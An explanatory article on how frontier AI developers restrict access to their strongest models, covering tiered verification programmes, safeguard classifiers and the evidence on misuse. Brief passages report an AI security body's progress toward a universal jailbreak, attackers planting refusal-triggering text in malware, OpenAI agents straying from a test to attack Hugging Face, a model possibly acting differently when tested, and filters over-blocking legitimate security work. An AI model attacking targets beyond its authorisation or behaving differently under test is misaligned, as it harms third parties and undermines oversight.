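# Restricted access to frontier AI models and the regulation of their distribution

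## What is a restricted model, and what is a second-tier one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A developer restricts such a model by supplying it, or the version with the fewest safeguards, only to customers the developer has approved. Other customers get a second-tier model, which may be a version of the restricted model with more safeguards, a smaller model from the same family, or a model from an earlier generation.

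For several years the leading AI companies sold their best models to almost anyone who could pay. That changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic supplied it only to about 50 organisations. By November Anthropic was selling a successor in two forms. One was available to the public, and Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that the other was sold only to approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Supporters of restricting access want to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, or at least give the people who protect computer systems a head start. Critics object that it lets a few companies decide who may use the strongest tools.

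### What the customer receives

A trained model is, in practical terms, a file of weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's involvement. If anyone may download the file, the model is called open-weight.

The developer can also keep the model file and sell access to the model. A customer's software can send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on the provider's computers. A finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent that writes and runs code for its user, adds software around the model, which the developer also controls.

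| | Downloadable weights | API | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The model itself | Answers to whatever requests its software sends | A service built for certain tasks |
| What the developer can see | Nothing after the download | Requests, answers and the account behind them, as far as the contract allows | The same, and how people use the surrounding software |
| What it can limit | Little, beyond licence terms and built-in protections that users may remove | Who has an account, for what purpose, how many requests, which answers | The same, and the tools and forms of output on offer |
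| What it can revoke | No copy already made | An account, a capability or the whole model | The same |

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, attributed these differences to the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets people use the model in certain ways without letting them copy it. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute, because no part of it allows only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction.

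API access is less uniform than the table suggests. When Anthropic launched its strongest models in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on them so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. By November eligible customers could still use the newest versions with no retention, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile testing automated monitoring of records that customers store on their own systems. Revoking access is simpler. According to notices on its June launch page, Anthropic suspended access to both of its new models and later restored it, which a publisher of open weights could not have done.

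A developer can also offer a strong model inside a product to people it would not trust with the API. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside Anthropic's cybersecurity verification programme can use Mythos 5.2, the restricted model, inside a product called Claude Security. The product scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them, which is a much narrower use than a model that will attempt any hacking task a customer types in.

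### Model, safeguards, amount and time

"Restricted" can refer to four separate decisions, and a single launch may involve several. The simplest is to withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave outsiders no form of access to Mythos Preview.

A developer can instead offer the model to everyone and vary its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit what a user can get from it. Anthropic did this in June, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the underlying model is the same. Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, along with suspected distillation, the training of another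 model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic removes the safeguards by field. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters.

Providers can also limit how much customers use a model. Ordinary subscriptions included Fable 5 until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to require extra usage credits, citing a shortage of computing capacity. Shevlane had proposed quotas to stop customers from collecting enough outputs to train a copy of a model. An outsider cannot tell from the cap alone which reason is behind it.

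Finally, a restriction can apply to when a model is released. OpenAI presented its new flagship on 3 September 2026, before most people could try it, as Schoon (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*. While a restriction is in force, a delayed model is easy to mistake for one withheld for good. Mythos Preview seemed to be permanently withheld because Anthropic had said it did not plan to make it generally available. Nine weeks later, the public could buy Fable 5, which Anthropic places in the same class. For most customers, the April restriction turned out to be a delay, followed by a set of filters.

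The filters exist because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both good and bad ends. An engineer who wants to repair a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may ask for help finding it in the same words. In biology, Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a viral shell, a skill that helps in designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task.

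If a request does not reveal its purpose, the developer can refuse everyone, serve everyone or find out who is asking. Shevlane called the last option a procedural control, as opposed to one built into the software. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis can vet its customers and turn away those who intend to diagnose, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a stronger model or the same model with fewer safeguards, apply that idea to hacking and biology. Shevlane also described a second level of dual use, in which people modify a system designed only for beneficial purposes until it serves harmful ones. Control over use therefore means little without control over the weights.

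### Three kinds of second-tier model

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the clearest current example of a safeguarded version. It has the same underlying model and standard price as Mythos 5.2, but its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). How much the blocks affect a customer depends almost entirely on the customer's line of work. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions with the June version triggered no diversion, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions. That figure is an average across all users, based on the company's own early data, and a professional penetration tester would fare far worse. The filters have since loosened. According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 produces about 55% fewer blocks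 than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

A smaller sibling belongs to the same family as the leading model but costs less to run and can do less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. The gap in ability can be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the previous Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price ($2 rather than $10 per million input tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI also sells Astra, so customers who choose Sol usually do so to save money. Sol would become a second-tier model in the full sense only if OpenAI reserved Astra for vetted users.

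Claude Opus 4.8 is an example of a second-tier model from an earlier generation. In June it was Anthropic's next most capable model after the Mythos class. By November Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but Opus 4.8 still answered the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked, while Opus 5 answered the blocked biology requests. A single customer can therefore use two kinds of second-tier model, Fable for most work and an older Opus model for the blocked requests.

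A rule written for one kind of model can have unintended results when applied to another. A law covering every model whose hacking ability passed some threshold with the safeguards switched off would include both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, since they share the same underlying model. If the law instead considered what customers actually receive, it would exclude Fable for as long as the classifiers held. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but those tests included no attempts to evade them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, did try to evade them, and within a brief testing window it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat the safeguards across the board. A smaller model from the same family is a simpler case, because its limits lie in the model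 itself and rewording a request can't give it abilities it lacks.

The same problem affects security rules. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have essentially the same model as Mythos, without the classifiers, which are separate systems. If a law allowed looser protection for the public model's weights, strict protection of the restricted model's weights would serve little purpose. Looser protection might be reasonable if the public model were a separate, smaller model.

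The distinction also matters for customer remedies. A duty to publish how often filters block legitimate work, and to offer an appeal, would help the security researcher whose work Fable's filters block. It would not help with the difference between Sol and Astra, because those models differ in ability. A limit on how long the public may have to wait suits earlier generations but would not affect Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic released on the same day. Age in itself is not a sign of safety either. Anthropic mentions that Opus 4.6, an even older model, has no safeguards that block cyber requests, so a law that exempted old models would rely entirely on their limited ability.

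### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Withholding a language model was new in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared the full model would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the result. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics in the field, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention.

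OpenAI went on to publish GPT-2 in stages, with a version of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) cites minimal evidence of misuse, along with the benefits people had found, as grounds for publishing the two largest versions. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding the full model made little difference. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence after nine months could mean that the model was harmless, that the caution had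 worked or that misuse had gone unnoticed.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access, which it could not do with published weights. The API began as a private beta, and any application built on it had to pass a review of its purpose, its users and how open-ended it was. In September, the company also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

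Shevlane's 2022 chapter supplied the theory, defining structured access as a controlled interaction between user and system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from bypassing the controls by modifying or reproducing the system. GPT-3 was an early example, but GPT-2 did not qualify, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and because OpenAI could not control the copies once people had downloaded them. Staging a release also gives no protection if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

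Shevlane took seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replied that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also argued that wider availability does not necessarily favour the weak, since the police keep the power to arrest even when handcuffs become common. This is a fair point against assuming that open weights spread power evenly, but it does not make the developer accountable. For that, Shevlane looked to governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access, which he presented as work still to do.

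Throughout this period, an API was seen as the restricted alternative to open weights. In April 2026 Anthropic, which already kept its weights private, also closed the API to the general public for Mythos Preview. Shevlane had foreseen different tiers of access for different kinds of user, but Anthropic was now applying them to its best model, having previously sold its best models to anyone. Just Security was sceptical of how much this could achieve, judging that restriction "only buys time" because competitors would soon have similar abilities. It also reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The older dispute over open weights continues, but there is now also a dispute over whether the API itself should be open to everyone, which affects customers who never wanted the weights.

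## How do laboratories restrict access today?

By the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling their newest general-purpose models through the API to any paying customer. They reserved some kinds of help for vetted users, mainly with hacking and, in Anthropic's case, biology. For these users, Anthropic lifts filters from a model that anyone can buy, while OpenAI also trains separate models for security work. Google offers vetted users who defend computer systems a version of its frontier model without the usual limits on hacking.

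### Anthropic: from Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The first 50 or so partners searched their own software for vulnerabilities and had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many maintained code that other organisations depend on.

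According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is based on the damage an attack on an organisation would do, so a skilled and honest security consultant with small clients would not meet it. Partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not list. Anthropic did not think 200 organisations were enough, and expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools.

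The obstacle to wider access was building filters that were both strong and precise. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, but used classifiers to withhold those abilities. The classifiers blocked dual-use security work as a whole, which is much easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

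Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5. It promised a broader trusted-access programme but had no clear timeline, Axios reported. That month a US government directive also interrupted access to both models.

In August Anthropic let its scanning product, Claude Security, run on Mythos 5 and began working with security companies to build the model into their tools. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less room to do that. This reasoning holds for steering, but an attacker can also use a list of unpatched flaws. Anthropic answers that customers scan code they own, but does not explain in the post how it checks ownership.

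Direct access followed in October through the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had a single level and loosened safeguards only on less capable Claude models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the writing of exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

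Individuals with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months after Glasswing began, an independent bug hunter with a passport and a phone camera could apply to use Mythos. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### OpenAI: Trusted Access, Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, offered three levels of access when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised work such as penetration testing. In June 2026, OpenAI expanded the programme under the name Daybreak and released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the company's *Daybreak* (2026). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work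 and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and exploit development.

Blue customers get fewer refusals, but not on the newest models. OpenAI's programme guide lists GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol among the models that refuse them less often. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue customers face the same safeguards as everyone else. A hospital's security team with Blue approval must therefore choose between the best general model and an older one that refuses less often. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, and early testing was under way in November, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

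The Red tier is open only to approved organisations, which get fewer refusals on the newest general models. On 5 November OpenAI gave the whole tier access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The same day it launched the newer GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a further approval. ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* names Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among the first customers. Most of these six companies sell security products. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks.

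OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it reserves for systems that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws without human help. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model available to ordinary customers, is not far behind on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability. Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a restricted specialised model from the previous generation. The public flagship therefore outperformed the earlier restricted model on this test, and only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using that skill.

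The models themselves can also pose a risk. In July, OpenAI's own agents strayed from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an OpenAI test modelled on that incident, GPT-6 Cyber left forbidden targets alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for the previous version. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cyber preparedness work, conceded that a model might detect that it was being tested and behave differently, according to ENTER.CO. This makes the result weaker evidence about real use and helps explain why OpenAI also advises customers to isolate the model and review its actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists further protections, including monitoring for actions the user has not authorised.

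Daybreak also gives its members early access to general models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Daybreak organisations were to get it a few days before subscribers and API developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough time to scan important code, but probably not enough to fix the problems the scan finds.

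### Google: Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and initially restricted access to it, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). By early November, Google was offering Argon without its cyber guardrails to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program, according to Shao. Google had previously promoted a small, cheap model for security work that customers could run repeatedly over large codebases. Shao does not describe Fairwind's selection criteria or report whether ordinary customers could by then use Argon with the guardrails on.

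### Who gets what, and at what price

The table shows the main offers at the start of December 2026. Prices are per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Offer | Who can use it | Input / output price | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | $8 / $40 | Filters on cybersecurity and biology; an older model answers many blocked requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Approved organisations and individuals | $8 / $40 | Looser for defensive security work |
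| Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Approved organisations, up to 75 users each | $8 / $40 | Looser for penetration testing and exploit development as well |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Approved testers of critical systems, up to 25 users each | $8 / $40 | Looser for the riskiest authorised tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, life sciences | Approved researchers | $8 / $40 | Adjusted for biology |
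| GPT-6.2 Astra | Any paying API customer and most paid ChatGPT plans | $8 / $40 | Standard, including for Daybreak Blue |
| Older general models through Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | No separate price in the programme guide | Fewer refusals for defensive work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra through Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | No separate price in the programme guide | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks as well |
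| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red organisations | $20 / $100 | Fewer refusals, with extra monitoring and blocks on high-risk activity |
| Gemini 4 Argon through Fairwind | Vetted defenders | None given by Shao | No cyber guardrails |

The two November flagships, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cost the same and are both on open sale. Developers can buy Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available on its API on 17 November, the day it launched the model, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Neither company requires buyers to go through its security programme first.

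Fable 5.2 performs almost as well as Mythos 5.2 outside the filtered fields. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents. Its comparison table lists only Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design. Anthropic now restricts access by subject, whereas in April it restricted the whole model.

The companies price their restricted versions differently. Anthropic charges verified customers nothing extra per token for Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber costs two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, based on the price reported in C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*.

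### What happens to a risky request

If a Fable customer asks for an exploit for a flaw in a web server, classifiers flag the request. Most Claude applications then pass it automatically to an older Opus model, but API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. A company whose agent works unattended for hours therefore needs to decide in advance what should happen if one step triggers the classifiers.

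OpenAI uses two layers of protection. Separate systems screen requests, and the model is also trained to refuse some of them. Tests reported in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) suggest what each layer contributes. The company gave its models high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removed the screening systems. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

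The model's own training stopped nearly all requests like these, so removing the outer screen made almost no difference. One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. Sol refused with and without the outer screen, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6 Cyber answered. OpenAI needed a separate model for Red customers because removing the outer screen would not have given penetration testers what they wanted. Blue approval is therefore of little use to anyone who needs exploits, although it may help a good deal with milder requests that the outer screen blocks by mistake.

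### How often do safeguards block legitimate work?

None of these figures measures the share of legitimate requests that safeguards block, and calculating that share requires someone to judge which requests were legitimate. OpenAI's test contains only high-risk requests, so Sol's 1.5% doesn't indicate how likely a refusal is during an ordinary code review. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, includes every session in which the safeguards triggered, whether or not the user had a legitimate purpose.

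The 55% fall in blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is more revealing because Anthropic also claims, according to Help Net Security, that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If both claims are right and customers were making similar requests, around half of the earlier blocks gave no protection. However, the 55% figure comes from Anthropic's own applications, and customers who build on the API may have had a different experience.

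In the same month, by contrast, OpenAI warned that stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Security professionals had been complaining since at least the summer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across frontier models. In November, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. These reports show that the problem is real, but not how common it is.

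Approved users can still have requests refused. Anthropic tells verified customers to expect its filters to block some permitted work while it refines them, and OpenAI gives Daybreak users a similar warning.

### One application from start to finish

To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm, for example, must have an administrator apply on behalf of the whole firm from a business or API account. Anthropic checks the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

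The firm then describes its work and proves that it does it. A recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, a recognised testing accreditation or another accepted membership is enough proof. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its services. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

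The firm must also secure its accounts, because a thief who takes over a verified account gets the looser safeguards too. It must confirm that it uses login methods that resist phishing, runs background checks, works on devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the firm's own declaration for much of this, though its software enforces some of the settings. For example, an API workspace stays inactive until the firm turns off ordinary API keys, which work like passwords for software. Defense Access is less strict, but from 15 December 2026 it too will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys.

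Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. A penetration-testing firm can use Defense Access while it waits, if it qualifies. Red Team approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. Testing clients' networks, the firm's main job, requires a second approval that takes about a week. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

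Once a firm has access, Anthropic keeps records of its use to look for abuse, and people review some of the activity that automated systems flag. Some customers are exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos, and their exemption also applies in the programme as long as their use is internal. These customers may well be among the most trustworthy, but Anthropic has less to examine if one of their accounts is misused.

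If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at any time and at its sole discretion. It can also remove the firm for serving clients without the second approval. If an API customer exceeds its limit of 75 users, every workspace loses the looser safeguards until the number falls. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but the programme page describes no appeal for a firm whose access is withdrawn.

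OpenAI's process for individuals relies more on securing the login. Applicants for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in. Approved users still have to turn Daybreak on before the safeguards change. They may not use it to serve customers, for which OpenAI has a separate partner programme. By default, OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to requests from network addresses that the customer has registered.

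### How the companies choose

Anthropic's criteria are most specific for Red Team Access, where applicants can see which certificates, accreditations and documents count. Specialized Access is less transparent. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and describe what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic then reviews each application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but does not explain whether officials can veto applicants or how they treat foreign ones. This matters to a European grid operator, which would have to submit its testing plans to a review involving another country's government.

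OpenAI names four considerations for Daybreak: identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It does not explain how it weighs them. The last one could favour a large security company over a local hospital, because the company protects thousands of customers. The programme guide gives no separate criteria for GPT-6 Cyber, but it states that a commercial contract cannot guarantee access.

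Neither company reports on its programme page how many applicants it rejects or why, so outsiders cannot check whether small firms, independent researchers or foreign applicants are rejected more often than others. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals participate in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA, but without the number of applicants, readers cannot tell how selective the programme is. A testing firm that Anthropic rejects can at least use the company's detailed list to work out which document to improve before it reapplies, while OpenAI gives rejected firms only four broad considerations.

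## Does restricting access make misuse less likely?

Attacks that never happened are hard to count, so nobody can directly measure how much misuse a restriction prevents. The safety case for restricting a model with strong hacking skills rests instead on four claims:

1. The model gives attackers help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. Safeguards cannot yet separate good requests from bad ones reliably, so the developer has to choose its users.
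3. Defenders can use a head start to find and fix weaknesses.
4. The head start lasts long enough to matter.

The evidence suggests that the models help attackers and that restricting access could realistically give defenders a head start of several months. The main weakness is that defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them.

### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a dual-use capability than others get. The researchers who coined the term in 2025, and who returned to it in Lawfare, hoped to tilt the balance in cybersecurity towards defence. They complained that developers usually considered how people might misuse a capability without checking which defenders could safely use it. Their framework offers three approaches:

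| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk capabilities | Vetted users in tiers, with identity checks and monitoring | Complicated to run and slow for legitimate users |
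| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a state | A few carefully chosen defenders | Most defenders go without |

A developer can combine these approaches. Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners, was close to Deny by Default. The verification programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run are forms of Manage Access.

To choose an approach, the developer rates the model's hacking skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. The developer also sets a goal and looks for the defenders who can achieve it. If the goal is fewer flaws in new open-source software, for example, the programmers who write it need access more than the teams that respond to attacks.

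The framework judges defenders by how much depends on them and by how secure and technically able they are. Apple and Microsoft rate highly on both and get priority. Critical organisations with few experts, such as many water and power companies, also get priority but need more support. Independent security researchers come next. Few people depend on any one of them, but they can find flaws in software that millions use.

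The framework generally sets stricter requirements for defenders as models become more capable, which disadvantages some of the organisations that most need help. A hospital with weak security is an easy target, but that weakness also makes it risky to give the hospital a powerful hacking model, because a thief could take over its account. The framework partly addresses this by giving access to software suppliers and security companies that protect many other organisations.

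The researchers who developed the framework wrote in Lawfare, when OpenAI's restricted model was still GPT-5.4-Cyber, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences where organisations most needed them. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, also calls the companies' programmes limited in scope and urges the US government to lead a larger effort.

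Tight restrictions can also backfire. If attackers steal a similar model or build their own, defenders who never had access will be unprepared for it. The framework calls this an "offensive overhang".

### How much do the models help attackers?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

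AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial focus that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

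These ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not determine whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. There are still many potential victims, since many schools, hospitals and water utilities struggle to afford even basic security tools.

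A restriction can only deny attackers what a model adds to the tools they already have. Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale, completed half of the steps on average. GPT-5.5, also on sale to the public, completed as many attacks as the April version of Mythos Preview. Safeguards may have kept attackers from using these two public models so freely. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore withheld a real improvement, but attackers could probably already get some of the same help.

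Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports a similar argument from sceptics: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence that releasing such a model need not lead quickly to disaster. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without safeguards, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

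In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security researcher Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which does not say whether Mozilla put the same effort into both searches.

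Models have continued to improve. The security testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is on general sale with safeguards.

### Can safeguards tell attackers from defenders?

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic blocked most security work instead of trying to tell attackers from defenders. AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak suggests that even this cruder approach is not secure.

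Filters of this kind hold back defenders. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from a technology services company, says that leading models refuse to analyse exploits, malware and evidence from attacks in progress. It also says that some attackers now put text in their malware to trigger those refusals, so that the model stops helping investigators. WWT has a commercial interest in the subject, and the post does not establish how common the trick is, but the mechanism is plausible because a filter that reacts to dangerous-looking material will also react when that material comes from a victim's computer.

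Attackers who can't access restricted models have other options. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hardly hindered AISI's tests. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on what open-weight models can already do. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, blocking the request hurts defenders and protects almost nobody. If only the newest closed models can provide that help, the block denies it to attackers as well as defenders and may be justified. Developers should therefore loosen their filters as open-weight models improve. Anthropic partly achieves this by passing many blocked requests to an older Opus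 model, which still gives the customer some help.

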